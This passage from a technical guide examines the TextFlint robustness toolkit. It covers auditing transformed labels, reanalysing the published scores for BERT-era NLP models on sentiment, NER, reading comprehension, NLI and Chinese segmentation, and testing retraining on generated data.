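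$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two sets of answers agree and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The researchers called 0.57 moderate. Some of the mismatches came from people setting different thresholds for how large a change had to be before it counted, so a mismatch doesn't always mean a bad example.

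### What a noisy test can still do

A test that contains invalid examples can still be useful. Yu and colleagues found 12 real errors among 50 sentences with BERT-Attack, and a developer looking for faults may be happy to read all 50 to get those 12. Chen and colleagues also argue against requiring altered text to look natural, since the test is meant to imitate what a model will receive.

This defence works for finding faults. It is weaker when someone wants to know how often a model fails, because wrong labels lower the score of a perfectly good model. For a two-way task, if $v$ is the share of labels that are still valid and $a$ is the model's true accuracy on the transformed texts, the measured accuracy is

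$$A = va + (1-v)(1-a)$$

provided that the model is equally accurate on the examples with valid and invalid labels. With 90 per cent valid labels, a true accuracy of 90 per cent appears as 82 per cent. If the model also scored 90 per cent on the originals, a report would show a drop of 8 points where there was no loss of robustness.

Comparisons between models are more reliable. Under the same conditions, a second model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent would score 74, so the better model still comes first and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. The order reverses only if more than half the labels are wrong. In practice, though, the wrong labels may favour one model. A model that ignores "not" would gain on every example where the negation should have changed the label, and could overtake a better model with well under half the labels wrong.

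### Auditing a sample of the data

A user can measure label validity on their own data by having people do the task. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) shows a good way to do this for machine reading comprehension (MRC). Two annotators read each altered passage and marked the shortest span that answered the question, or left the answer blank if they thought the passage no longer contained one. The researchers compared these answers with the stored ones and calculated Cohen's kappa. A third person answered the questions on which the first two disagreed, and the majority decided. The following procedure adapts this method to TextFlint's output.

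1. Draw 100 examples at random from each transformed file, and about 50 from the paired file of originals. Don't draw them from the model's failures, where false alarms collect.
2. Remove the labels and the names of the transformations, and mix the examples together. Avoid showing anyone both versions of the same text, because a reader who remembers the original may repeat its label without thinking.
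3. Ask two people to perform the task separately: judge the opinion about the burgers, tag the names, mark the answer or divide the sentence into words. Let them answer "can't tell". They need to be fluent in the language and to have the dataset's labelling rules, which is especially important for Chinese word segmentation.
4. Calculate how often the two agree, and have a third person decide the remaining cases. If they disagree often on the originals too, the instructions or the dataset's labels need attention before the transformation does.
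5. Compare the agreed answers with the stored labels. Then look at each mismatch beside its original and record the reason.

For the last step, a form with fixed categories is quicker and more consistent than free comments. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), which concerns models that evaluate images and text, used five: valid, no effect on the score, incorrectly applied, not relevant and not sure. For TextFlint, the record might look like this:

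| Transformed example | Stored label | Reader's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bu+ter was fresh" (Ocr; butter) | Positive | Positive | Valid |
| "The food was not good" (ReverseNeg; food) | Positive | Negative | Wrong label |
| "Everyone admired Washington" (CrossCategory) | Person | Can't tell | Answer not recoverable |
| "A wowoman and a man are talking" (SwapAnt) | Contradiction | Can't tell | Badly applied |

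If 5 of 100 sampled labels are wrong, the share of wrong labels in the whole file is probably between 2 and 11 per cent. This estimate is precise enough to distinguish a transformation that produces a few bad examples from one that regularly makes the label wrong.

The next step depends on the pattern of wrong labels. If they share a cause, such as negations in sentiment data, the user can drop that transformation for the task or write a rule that corrects the label. If they are scattered, the user can estimate their effect on the score. For a two-way task and a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, each 5 per cent of wrong labels artificially lowers the score by about 4 points, so a measured drop of 5 points would mean very little. For other tasks, it is simpler to rescore the model on only the audited examples with valid labels and their originals. A hundred examples won't give a precise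 score, but if most of a large drop disappears, the wrong labels probably caused it.

The readers' accuracy on the unaltered examples gives a human baseline for the dataset. If they match the stored labels on 48 of 50 originals (96 per cent) but on only 82 of 100 transformed examples, the transformation has lowered their accuracy by 14 points. A model whose accuracy also falls by 14 points on the same examples has lost no more than the readers did.

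## Reading the published robustness reports

TextFlint's developers published detailed results for five tasks in 2021. Some of the models they tested had learned only from the task's training examples. Others, such as BERT and its successors, had first learned from a large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. All of them predate today's large language models, so the scores are not a guide to current systems.

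The table gives the average scores that Gui and colleagues published for aspect-based sentiment analysis (ABSA), named entity recognition (NER), machine reading comprehension (MRC), natural language inference (NLI) and Chinese word segmentation (CWS). Each average covers ten models for ABSA, NER and MRC, and eight for NLI. The last two columns come from subtracting and dividing the published scores.

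| Task and measure | Transformation | Original | Transformed | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABSA, accuracy | RevTgt | 86.83 | 31.16 | 55.67 | 64% |
| | AddDiff | 86.83 | 66.55 | 20.28 | 23% |
| | RevNon | 87.78 | 67.73 | 20.05 | 23% |
| NER, F1 | CrossCategory | 91.06 | 44.28 | 46.78 | 51% |
| | OOV | 91.06 | 64.32 | 26.74 | 29% |
| | SwapLonger | 91.06 | 65.10 | 25.96 | 29% |
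| | EntTypos | 91.81 | 82.69 | 9.12 | 10% |
| | ConcatSent | 91.07 | 89.45 | 1.62 | 2% |
| MRC, exact match | AddSentDiverse | 74.63 | 28.25 | 46.38 | 62% |
| | PerturbAnswer | 74.66 | 58.06 | 16.60 | 22% |
| | ModifyPos | 75.31 | 74.42 | 0.89 | 1% |
| NLI, accuracy | NumWord | 86.00 | 50.60 | 35.40 | 41% |
| | AddSent | 87.12 | 61.52 | 25.60 | 29% |
| | SwapAnt | 88.58 | 65.25 | 23.33 | 26% |
| | Overlap | None | 71.56 | | |
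| CWS, F1 | SwapContraction | 92.26 | 86.43 | 5.83 | 6% |

### Restaurant reviews

RevTgt, which reverses the opinion about the target, caused the largest average drop in the table, yet some models' answers hardly changed. A model that gave the same answers before and after the reversal would be right only where it had been wrong before, so its new score couldn't exceed its original error rate. MemNet, a 2016 model without pretraining, scored 19.30 per cent, just above its original error rate of 18.54 per cent. IAN, from 2017, scored 17.71 per cent, compared with an original error rate of 16.17 per cent.

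A tendency to follow a review's overall tone doesn't fully explain these scores. Of the 847 test sentences, 265 were unsuitable for RevNon because they had no other aspect with the same sentiment as the target. Reversing the target's opinion in those sentences should therefore change the overall tone too, so a model that judged only the tone would get most of them right and score about 31 per cent. MemNet and IAN scored lower, perhaps because they missed negations such as "not tasty".

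The three tests can rank these five models quite differently. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. TD-LSTM uses two LSTMs, which read towards the target from opposite ends of the sentence.

| Model | RevTgt | RevNon | AddDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.42 → 19.30 | 85.91 → 73.42 | 84.42 → 44.63 |
| TD-LSTM | 86.42 → 22.42 | 87.29 → 79.58 | 86.42 → 81.35 (misprint corrected) |
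| BERT-base | 90.44 → 37.17 | 90.55 → 52.46 | 90.44 → 55.96 |
| BERT+aspect | 90.32 → 62.59 | 91.41 → 57.04 | 90.32 → 81.58 |
| LCF-BERT | 90.32 → 53.48 | 90.55 → 61.09 | 90.32 → 86.78 |

Pretraining helped with RevTgt. The three models built on BERT lost 39 points on average, compared with 63 for the other seven. But under RevNon, which reverses the opinion about a different aspect, the BERT models lost 34 points and the others only 14. A model that responds strongly to opinion words does better when the label changes but is also easier to mislead with an opinion about another aspect.

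Gui and colleagues concluded that pretraining improves generalisation from a comparison of BERT+aspect with the LSTM under AddDiff, which adds opposite opinions about other aspects. BERT+aspect lost 8.74 points and the LSTM lost 39.79. But the two models differ in their input as well as in pretraining, because BERT+aspect receives the aspect and a plain LSTM normally doesn't. BERT-base, which judging by its name doesn't receive the aspect either, lost 34.48 points, almost as much as the LSTM. TD-LSTM, which has no pretraining but is given the target's position, lost only 5.07.

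TD-LSTM averages 61 per cent across the three transformed sets, BERT-base 49 and BERT+aspect 67. On these tests, information about which aspect to judge mattered more than pretraining, though the best models had both.

### Names in news reports

The developers tested ten NER models on finding and classifying the names in CoNLL 2003, a dataset of news stories. CrossCategory, which replaces names with ambiguous ones or ones from another category, lowered all ten models' scores to a narrow range of 41.33 to 47.19. Under OOV, which inserts unfamiliar names, the scores varied more, from 43.55 to 73.45.

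| Model | Original | CrossCategory | OOV | SwapLonger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-CRF | 88.48 | 41.33 | 43.55 | 54.50 |
| TENER | 91.35 | 45.43 | 55.67 | 51.10 |
| Flair | 92.24 | 45.30 | 73.45 | 66.13 |
| BERT-base (cased) | 91.42 | 44.42 | 68.71 | 79.28 |

Models with such different designs may have fallen to the same score because they all rely on what they learned about a name instead of the sentence around it, or because even a human reader couldn't recover many of the stored tags. Either way, CrossCategory scores are poor evidence for choosing between models.

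The OOV and SwapLonger results are more useful because the models' scores differ. Flair did best on unfamiliar names (OOV). Its language model processes text character by character, so it can use the spelling of a name it has never seen. BERT did best on long names (SwapLonger). Its two versions, one that keeps capital letters (cased) and one that converts everything to lower case (uncased), averaged 78.77, compared with 61.68 for the other eight models.

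Joining sentences (ConcatSent) lowered the uncased BERT's score by only 0.36 points. A difference that small can come from the scoring software. *If You Build Your Own NER Scorer, Non-replicable Results Will Come* (Lignos and Kamyab, 2020) compared two scorers on CoNLL 2003 and found that one gave F1 scores about 0.5 points higher. The scorers differed in how they treated improper tag sequences, such as a tag that continues a name with no tag before it to begin the name. A user should score the original and transformed files with the same software, and shouldn't rely on differences of half a point or less between scores from different papers.

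### The commercial services

Gui and colleagues also tested NER services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on the same dataset, counting only people, places and organisations.

| Service | Original | CrossCategory | OOV | SwapLonger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 69.68 | 33.01 | 56.27 | 57.63 |
| Google | 59.14 | 28.30 | 48.53 | 53.40 |
| Microsoft | 82.69 | 43.37 | 60.18 | 52.51 |
| Average | 70.50 | 34.89 | 54.99 | 54.51 |

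The original scores are low partly because the services follow different labelling rules from CoNLL 2003. The developers examined 100 errors and found that Google's service often labelled a name inside another name, which CoNLL 2003 doesn't do. If the service returns "Bank of England" as an organisation and also "England" as a place, "England" counts as a mistake. Google's score of 59.14 therefore doesn't mean that the service misread two in every five names. Amazon's service was good at recognising people but confused places with organisations.

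Under CrossCategory, the services lost 35.61 points on average, against 46.78 for the ten research models. The services had started lower, however, and the relative drop was about 51 per cent for both groups, so the smaller loss doesn't show greater robustness. Under OOV the services were somewhat more robust, with a relative drop of 22 per cent compared with 29. TextFlint uses names that a model trained on CoNLL 2003 was unlikely to have seen, and a service trained on other text may have seen more of them.

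Microsoft's service led by 13 points on the original sentences but came last of the three with long names. Anyone who chose a service from the original scores alone would have picked the worst one for documents full of long company names.

EntTypos, which misspells names, had a milder effect, and the developers described the services as robust to slight spelling errors. The scores support this for Amazon (70.19 to 65.98) and Microsoft (83.42 to 78.47), but Google's fell from 62.41 to 50.87, a relative drop of 18 per cent and nearly twice the average for the research models.

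### Questions about Wikipedia passages

The developers tested reading comprehension on SQuAD 1.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Moving the answer to another part of the passage (ModifyPos) made almost no difference to the models' performance. Models trained on SQuAD therefore do not rely on the answer's position, but a model trained on a dataset whose answers cluster in the opening sentence could still learn to do so.

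AddSentDiverse inserts a misleading sentence before the one containing the answer, and this removed most of the pretrained models' advantage. The four pretrained models (BERT, ALBERT, XLNet and DistilBERT) averaged 81.19 per cent exact match on the originals, and the six others averaged 70.25. With the misleading sentence, the averages fell to 30.36 and 26.84, which narrowed the gap from about 11 points to less than 4. DrQA, a 2017 model, fell from 70.34 to 35.34 but scored higher than BERT, which fell from 79.25 to 27.93.

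PerturbAnswer rewords the sentence that contains the answer, and the pretrained models kept their full lead there (65.16 versus 53.32). Pretraining seems to have helped with unfamiliar wording but not much with deciding which of two similar sentences answers the question.

Comparing exact match with F1 gives an idea of how the models failed, because F1 gives credit for part of an answer:

| Transformation | Exact match | F1 | Gap before | Gap after |
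|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerturbAnswer | 74.66 → 58.06 | 83.09 → 70.51 | 8.43 | 12.45 |
| AddSentDiverse | 74.63 → 28.25 | 83.07 → 32.53 | 8.44 | 4.28 |

After the rewording, the gap between the two measures grew, so more of the answers were partly right. The models often found the right place but chose the wrong first or last word. After the false lead, the gap shrank, so most of the new errors shared no words with the correct answer. Better handling of answer boundaries might fix many of the errors that followed the rewording but few of those that followed the false lead.

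### What a set of contradictions measures

NumWord caused the largest average drop in NLI accuracy, which Gui and colleagues attributed to the numerical reasoning that the test requires. But NumWord produces only contradictions, so the average accuracy of 50.60% is just the share of those contradictions that the models recognised.

A model can fail this test without being bad at numbers. The two sentences in each pair are almost identical, and a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will answer "entailment" without comparing the numbers. Adding entailed pairs would help separate the two causes. For example, "Mr Zhang has 10 students" contradicts "Mr Zhang has more than 20 students" but entails "Mr Zhang has fewer than 20 students". A model that understands the numbers should get both kinds of pair right, while one that gets only the entailed pairs right may just favour entailment.

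The printed scores also show how small some of the tests were. Every NumWord score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 775. BERT-base's 49.16 per cent, for example, is 381 correct answers. The SwapAnt scores fit a total of 255 pairs in the same way. Each of MultiNLI's two evaluation sets has almost 10,000 pairs, so the NumWord test covered about 8 per cent of one set and the SwapAnt test about 3 per cent.

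NumWord has 775 pairs, so a score near 50 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. The eight models' NumWord scores lie between 46.84 and 54.71, so most of the differences are too small to rank the models. For SwapAnt the margin is about 6 points, but the scores vary more, from 50.20 for the smaller ALBERT model to 75.69 for the larger XLNet.

AddSent caused a larger drop than SwapAnt, although it only adds an irrelevant remark and keeps the label. Seven of the eight models lost between 22 and 31 points, while ALBERT-xxlarge lost only 10.78. TextFlint's default remark about the sun and the moon contains the word "not" twice. A model that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction may predict "contradiction" because of the remark, whatever the original pair was about. Running AddSent again with an equally certain remark that contains no negation would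 show how much of the drop comes from that word. In 2025, *MERGE* still found NLI models oversensitive to small changes that preserve the label.

In all four pairs of smaller and larger NLI models from the same family, the larger one scored higher under both SwapAnt and AddSent. Under NumWord, the larger models scored at most 5 points higher, and the larger ALBERT scored lower than the smaller one. These results can't show whether pretraining helps, because every NLI model in the table was pretrained.

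The average of 71.56 for Overlap, which builds its pairs from templates, is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the pairs were entailments. If half were, always giving the same answer would score 50, but if 70 per cent of the pairs had the same label, it could score 70, almost as high as the models' average.

### Why the drop in Chinese looks small

Replacing a short Chinese name with its full form (SwapContraction) lowered the average F1 for word segmentation by only 5.83 points. F1 counts every word in the sentence, and SwapContraction leaves most of them unchanged, so the small drop doesn't show that segmentation models are more robust than the others.

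Suppose a sentence has 20 words and a model divides it perfectly. TextFlint then replaces 中国 (China) with 中华人民共和国 (People's Republic of China), which the corpus treats as one word, and the model splits it into three. The model has now returned 22 words, 19 of them correct, out of 20 in the reference:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 19}{20 + 22} \approx 0.905$$

The model failed on the only word that changed, but its F1 fell by less than 10 points. In sentences like this one, an average drop of 5.83 points would mean that models failed on more than half of the replaced words. In CrossCategory, the replaced names are the items that the score counts, so failures on them lower F1 much more.

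The share of replaced words that the model segments correctly would be a better measure. A user can calculate it by comparing the boundaries around each replacement with the reference, then repeating this for the original words. Both numbers are necessary because some of the original words were already difficult to segment.

### General changes and combined tests

The developers published most results for universal transformations as charts. The charts show that writing everything in capital letters (WordCase) noticeably lowered almost every model's score in part-of-speech tagging and in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. For BERT on CoNLL 2003, Gui and colleagues identified scanning errors, keyboard errors, random typing errors and common misspellings as the main weaknesses, and suggested putting a spelling corrector in front of the model. That could help with ordinary words,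 but the corrector may also change a rare surname into a common word, so it needs testing on names.

The long report does give scores for two universal transformations, SpellingError (common misspellings) in NER and SwapSyn (synonyms) in NLI. SpellingError lowered F1 by an average of 13.55 points. Flair again did well, losing 8.91 points, while the uncased BERT lost 20.51. EntTypos, the task-specific test that misspells only names, lowered F1 less than SpellingError did. SwapSyn lowered NLI accuracy by 6.49 points, with little variation between models.

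Gui and colleagues also combined OOV with SpellingError. They reported that the pair lowered TENER's F1 by 45.56 points, more than the sum of the separate drops of 20.18 and 11.03 points. If that were right, unfamiliar names and misspellings would worsen each other's effect on the model.

The comparison uses the wrong model's score. The table of combined tests lists the last seven OOV results in a different order from the main NER table, which puts them beside the wrong models. TENER has the scores that the main table gives for Pooled-Flair. The main table is almost certainly right, because each model has the same original score there under OOV, CrossCategory and SwapLonger, as it should when the tests use the same sentences.

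| TENER's drops in F1 | OOV | SpellingError | Sum | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed with the combined tests | 20.18 | 11.03 | 31.21 | 45.56 |
| With the OOV scores from the main table | 35.68 | 11.03 | 46.71 | 45.56 |

With the correct figures, TENER's combined drop is slightly less than the sum of its separate drops, the opposite of what the developers state. The same is true of the other nine models.

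A plain sum isn't the best standard, since a model can't fail twice on the same name. If the two changes caused failures independently, the average F1 for the pair should be roughly

$$90.95 \times \frac{64.32}{91.06} \times \frac{77.73}{91.28} \approx 54.7$$

The printed average is higher, at 58.71, so the two changes seem to damage many of the same answers instead of reinforcing each other.

Two more errors affect this part of the results. The NER models Elmo and Flair have the same combined score, 70.53, but the column's printed average matches the scores only if one of them should be about 66.6. In NLI, the eight scores for NumWord with SwapSyn average 47.11, but the printed average is 48.28. Depending on which average is right, adding SwapSyn to NumWord lowered accuracy by another 3.5 or 2.3 points, less than the 6.49 points lost with SwapSyn alone.

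### Checking the headline claims

Testing all 95 models on all 6,903 transformed datasets would take about 656,000 evaluations. Gui and colleagues reported just over 67,000, so they tested each model on only part of the collection. This is expected, because a segmentation model can't answer questions about a passage. The reported total works out to about ten models per dataset, which matches most of the printed tables. The three totals are consistent, but the paper also mentions evaluating "hundreds of models", which doesn't fit 95.

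The most quoted claim is that BERT's accuracy declined by "more than 50%" on tasks such as ABSA, NER and NLI. These are BERT's largest printed drops:

| Task | Test | Scores | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABSA | RevTgt, BERT-base | 90.44 → 37.17 | 53.27 | 59% |
| NER | CrossCategory, cased BERT | 91.42 → 44.42 | 47.00 | 51% |
| NLI | NumWord, BERT-base | 82.97 → 49.16 | 33.81 | 41% |
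| NLI | NumWord with SwapSyn, BERT-base | 82.97 → 44.26 | 38.71 | 47% |
| MRC | AddSentDiverse, BERT | 79.25 → 27.93 | 51.32 | 65% |

The claim holds for ABSA whether the drop is measured in percentage points or in relative terms. For NER, it holds only for the relative drop in F1, not accuracy, and only for the cased version (the uncased one lost 48 per cent). None of the printed NLI results supports it. The largest relative drop there was 47 per cent, for ALBERT-xxlarge under NumWord. The developers may have had a worse NLI result among the thousands they didn't print, but they could have named reading comprehension instead, where the claim holds on both measures.

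The size of the drop also depends on which BERT model the claim refers to. BERT+aspect, the version suited to the ABSA task, lost 27.73 points under RevTgt, a relative drop of 31 per cent. Xing and colleagues measured almost the same drop for their own BERT model that uses the aspect, so this smaller figure seems reliable.

The claim that almost all models performed significantly worse is true of many tests but not of ModifyPos or ConcatSent, where the changes were small. The tables for ABSA, NER, MRC and NLI give no margins of error, so "significantly" has no statistical meaning there.

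### Were the models "almost unusable"?

After listing these results in the long report, Gui and colleagues wrote that most of the models were "almost unusable in real scenarios". In the demonstration paper that August, they wrote instead that the robustness of most models needs to be improved, a milder claim that fits the evidence much better. They repeated the claim about BERT in that paper's introduction but left it out of the abstract.

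How well a model works in practice depends on how often its users' text contains the difficult change. If a share $q$ of the examples contains it, the model's overall score is roughly

$$S = (1-q)\,S_{\text{original}} + q\,S_{\text{transformed}}$$

If a fifth of restaurant reviews were as difficult as those from RevTgt, the average ABSA model's accuracy would be 76 per cent instead of 87. That is a serious loss, but many businesses could still use such a model to follow broad trends. If one name in 20 had a spelling error, the average NER score would fall only from 91.8 to about 91.4. CrossCategory's results are even less informative about performance in practice, because ordinary text rarely has a place name where only a person makes sense.

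The stronger wording is fair for some uses. A restaurant chain looking for the one complaint in an otherwise happy review needs the model to work on sentences like "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries". Most of the 2021 models were wrong on those more than half the time. The chain would not see this in an average over all reviews, because such sentences are a small part of the total.

### How to read a robustness report

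The same checks work on a report that TextFlint generates for a user's own model:

1. Calculate what a model would score by always giving the most common answer, and what it would score by repeating its original answers. A transformed score close to either one suggests that the model isn't responding to the change.
2. Find the number of examples. If the report leaves it out, look for the smallest difference between two accuracy scores. A difference of 0.4 points requires at least about 220 examples, allowing for rounding. Then work out the margin of error before ranking any models.
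3. Compare the models' order before and after the transformation. If the order stays the same, the result may not affect which model to choose, even when the drop is large.
4. When two models differ in several ways, look for a third that differs from one of them in a single way. Without one, the scores can't show which feature made the difference.
5. Recalculate the averages and look for identical rows. If an average doesn't match its column, check the individual scores before relying on any of them.
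6. Score the altered words or names separately when the usual measure covers the whole text.
7. Count how often the change occurs in a few hundred examples of real input, and use that share as $q$ in the formula above. If the change never occurs, its drop shouldn't influence the decision to use the model.

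## Retraining a model on the generated data

To repair a weakness that TextFlint has found, the user runs the toolkit on the training set instead of the test set, adds the altered examples to the original ones, retrains the model and repeats the robustness tests. Gui and colleagues call this adversarial training. The user generates the altered examples before training starts and then trains the model in the standard way, whereas the term often refers to searching for damaging changes during training.

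Suppose a model for aspect-based sentiment analysis (ABSA) does badly on AddDiff, which adds opposite opinions about other aspects. The user selects AddDiff, supplies the training file and adds only the altered examples to the training set, which already contains the originals. The model then trains on both "Tasty burgers, crispy fries" and an altered version that also complains about the service, with the burgers labelled "positive" in both. This should make the model rely less on the overall tone.

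### The developers' experiment

Gui and colleagues retrained ten ABSA models on data generated from the restaurant reviews with RevTgt, RevNon and AddDiff, then tested them on the same three transformations. They reported a significant improvement on all three transformations, but the ten models' individual scores support this for only two.

| Test | Average accuracy before | After, as printed | After, recalculated from the ten scores | Recalculated change in points |
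|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevTgt | 29.99 | 44.97 | 44.97 | +14.98 |
| RevNon | 68.23 | 72.96 | **66.18** | **−2.05** |
| AddDiff | 65.13 | 74.16 | 74.15 | +9.02 |

On RevNon, which reverses opinions about other aspects, five models improved and five got worse. A misprint in one model's score is unlikely to explain the wrong average. The printed score would have to be about 68 points too low, and only MGAN's 14.09 could be raised that much without exceeding 100. But MGAN's macro-F1 of 8.23 fits an accuracy of 14.09 exactly, as the next calculation shows.

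Two of the printed macro-F1 averages for the models before retraining are also wrong. The individual scores average 23.20 for RevTgt, not 14.96, and 43.40 for RevNon, not 49.99. With the correct figures, macro-F1 rose by about 5 points on RevTgt (the printed averages imply 13) and about 1 on AddDiff, but fell by about 5 on RevNon.

### Three models that seem to give only one answer

After retraining, some of the models appear to give the same answer to every input, which produces a recognisable pair of scores.

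Suppose there are three possible labels, and a share $p$ of the examples has the label that the model always gives. Its accuracy is $p$. For that label, its precision is also $p$ and its recall is 1, so the F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. The other two labels have an F1 of 0, because the model never gives them. The macro-F1 is the average of the three:

$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

An accuracy of 16.76 per cent should therefore give a macro-F1 of 9.57, and an accuracy of 78.52 per cent should give 29.32. Three models have scores that fit this relationship on all three tests. The table gives their printed accuracy and macro-F1 after retraining.

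| Model | RevTgt | RevNon | AddDiff | Answer that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 16.76 and 9.57 | 78.52 and 29.32 | 76.26 and 28.84 | Always "positive" |
| MemNet | 16.76 and 9.57 | 78.52 and 29.32 | 76.27 and 28.85 | Always "positive" |
| MGAN | 76.26 and 28.84 | 14.09 and 8.23 | 16.76 and 9.57 | Always "negative" |

The last column can be worked out from the number of examples. An accuracy of 76.26 per cent on AddDiff's 847 examples means 646 correct answers. The full test set has only 196 negative and 196 neutral examples, so the label must be "positive". RevTgt reverses the opinions in the examples, so always answering "negative" does well there, while always answering "positive" does badly.

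Only the models' predictions could prove this. But a model that varied its answers would be very unlikely to match the formula on three tests, and BERT-base and MemNet also have nearly identical scores.

Accuracy alone can overstate the benefit of retraining. BERT-base's accuracy on RevNon rises from 53.61 to 78.52, but its macro-F1 falls from 40.55 to 29.32. The largest accuracy gain in the experiment is MGAN's on RevTgt, from 14.99 to 76.26, which accounts for 6 of the 15 points by which the average rose.

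Always answering "positive" also beats the average retrained model on both RevNon (78.52 against 66.18) and AddDiff (76.26 against 74.15). On RevTgt, always answering "negative" scores 76.26. Only LCF-BERT scored higher after retraining, with 76.74, a difference of four examples.

Xing and colleagues retrained MemNet with the same three transformations in 2020, and its score on their combined test rose from 21.52 to 37.95, so the added data doesn't always cause such a collapse. A failed training run is a more likely explanation, and repeated runs would have revealed it.

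### Gains among the other seven models

The effect of retraining is clearer without the three collapsed models. The other seven improved on average from 32.67 to 48.56 on RevTgt and from 65.71 to 81.75 on AddDiff, but only from 68.63 to 70.10 on RevNon.

Retraining most clearly helped BERT+aspect, the BERT model that takes the aspect as an input. Its accuracy rose from 64.93 to 72.61 on RevTgt, from 56.70 to 72.50 on RevNon and from 78.39 to 92.21 on AddDiff, and its macro-F1 rose on all three.

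LCF-BERT also improved on all three in the printed results, but its AddDiff entry is doubtful. Three of the entry's four numbers match those for RevTgt, and the fourth differs by one digit (58.91 instead of 59.91). In the main ABSA results, the same model scored 86.78 on AddDiff before any retraining. Somebody probably copied the RevTgt entry into the wrong column, in which case the real effect on AddDiff is unknown.

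Three other models gained on one test and lost on another:

| Model | Change on RevTgt | Change on RevNon |
|---|---|---|
| TD-LSTM | +35.78 | −4.99 |
| ATAE-LSTM | +25.98 | −10.30 |
| TNet | +30.70 | −14.78 |

These models may simply have become more sensitive to negative words, which helps when the complaint is about the target but hurts when it is about something else. A model that had learned to match opinions to aspects should have improved in both cases.

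A small change in a single model's score is weak evidence that retraining had an effect. The ten models' RevTgt scores before retraining differ between the developers' two tables by 4.5 points on average, and by 11 for MGAN, presumably because they come from separate training runs. If so, the LSTM's loss of 3.64 points on RevTgt could easily be due to chance.

### Why testing on the same transformation isn't enough

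A model can improve on a transformation by learning patterns in the text the software generates. AddDiff puts its additions at the end of the review, usually after "but". A model that learned to ignore everything after the last "but" would do well on AddDiff, yet it would misjudge the burgers in "The fries were fine, but the burgers were terrible".

Xing and colleagues' retraining experiment provides good evidence of this problem, although they didn't present it that way. They used the Aspect Robustness Score, which counts an example as correct only if the model gets the original and every altered version right. A model that always gives the same answer fails whenever one of the versions reverses the target opinion. They didn't report accuracy on the original test set after retraining, but it can't be lower than the score. BERT scored 74.82 on restaurants after retraining, so it got at least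 74.82 per cent of the originals right, compared with 83.04 before. Its accuracy could therefore have fallen by up to 8 points.

All nine of their models improved on both restaurant and laptop reviews, by 13.64 to 36.79 points. (The abstract gives a maximum of 32.85 and the introduction 35.37, but neither matches the table.) Even BERT-Sent, which never receives the aspect and so can't learn to separate opinions about the burgers and the fries, improved by 35 points on the restaurant reviews.

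They also trained the models on MAMS, a set of real restaurant reviews in which every sentence contains conflicting opinions about at least two aspects. This training used no transformed examples.

| Restaurant reviews, Aspect Robustness Score | Ordinary training | MAMS | Ordinary plus transformed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Sent (no aspect) | 10.89 | 12.95 | 45.80 |
| BERT (with aspect) | 54.82 | 62.77 | 74.82 |
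| Average of nine models | 31.62 | 39.21 | 57.72 |

With real reviews, BERT-Sent barely improved, as expected of a model that doesn't know the aspect. Its large gain from transformed data must have come from something else, most likely regularities in the generated text. The added phrases also came from a list that Xing and colleagues had extracted from the entire dataset, so the same phrases could appear in both training and test data.

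Xing and colleagues thought transformed data worked better than MAMS because it covered all the possible changes to the other aspects. That may be part of the reason, but BERT-Sent's result suggests that the other models also improved partly by learning patterns in the generator's output. BERT's 8-point gain from MAMS is more trustworthy than its 20-point gain from transformed data, because when trained on MAMS it hadn't seen the kind of altered sentences used in the test.

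Wrong labels make the problem worse. If ReverseNeg adds "not" to positive reviews and keeps their labels, a model can learn to ignore "not". Its score will then rise on a test set with the same mistake. Transformations that produce only one label carry a similar risk. For example, an NLI model retrained on the contradictions from NumWord and SwapAnt might learn to label any two nearly identical sentences a contradiction.

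### A test with changes the model hadn't seen

Reich, Chen and colleagues (2022) later tested TextFlint's transformations on other kinds of text in a named entity recognition (NER) experiment. In *Leveraging Expert Guided Adversarial Augmentation For Improving Generalization in Named Entity Recognition*, they trained BERT on CoNLL 2003 news stories with examples altered by ConcatSent, EntTypos, CrossCategory and SwapLonger. They had to write their own CrossCategory and SwapLonger because TextFlint didn't offer them at the time, so the result is only partly a test of the toolkit's code.

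They used three test sets, none of which contained TextFlint's transformations:

- The original CoNLL 2003 test set.
- A challenge set of 1,000 sentences in which added or deleted words change a name's category. "Brazil", for example, becomes "Brazil University", and the correct tag changes from location to organisation. Two graduate students selected and corrected the sentences by hand.
- Fifty sentences from OntoNotes, another NER dataset. For this test, the models also trained on five OntoNotes examples of each class.

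The table gives F1 scores averaged over three training runs. Each percentage is the share of eligible training examples for which the researchers added an altered version.

| Training | Original test | Challenge set | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original data only | 90.82 | 71.80 | 58.72 |
| With TextFlint data, 10% | 88.85 | 54.04 | 66.67 |
| With TextFlint data, 30% | 89.71 | 60.32 | 65.88 |
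| With TextFlint data, 50% | 89.55 | 53.49 | 65.48 |
| With TextFlint data, 100% | 87.31 | 59.12 | 69.05 |

Retraining on the TextFlint data raised the OntoNotes score by 7 to 10 points, but lowered the original score by 1 to 3.5 points and the challenge score by 11 to 18. The OntoNotes gain is encouraging because the sentences are real text from another dataset. But it was measured on only 50 sentences, and Reich and colleagues chose ones in which names make up about half the words or more, far more than is typical.

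CrossCategory may be why performance fell on the challenge set. Its mismatched names and tags could train a model to rely less on the words inside a name, which are the best clue to the right tag in "Brazil University". This is a guess, because Reich and colleagues didn't retrain with each transformation separately.

Their own method shows the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar tests. When they added training examples made by the same rules as the challenge set, BERT's challenge score rose from 71.80 to between 86 and 88. Its OntoNotes score changed much less, from 58.72 to between 57.76 and 62.18. They had kept a quarter of the inserted words and phrases out of the training data. When they included these, the challenge scores rose by another 1 to 5 points, so part of the improvement came from recognising particular phrases.

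A technique called mixup reduced this problem. Instead of training on an original and an altered example separately, it blends the model's internal representations of the two:

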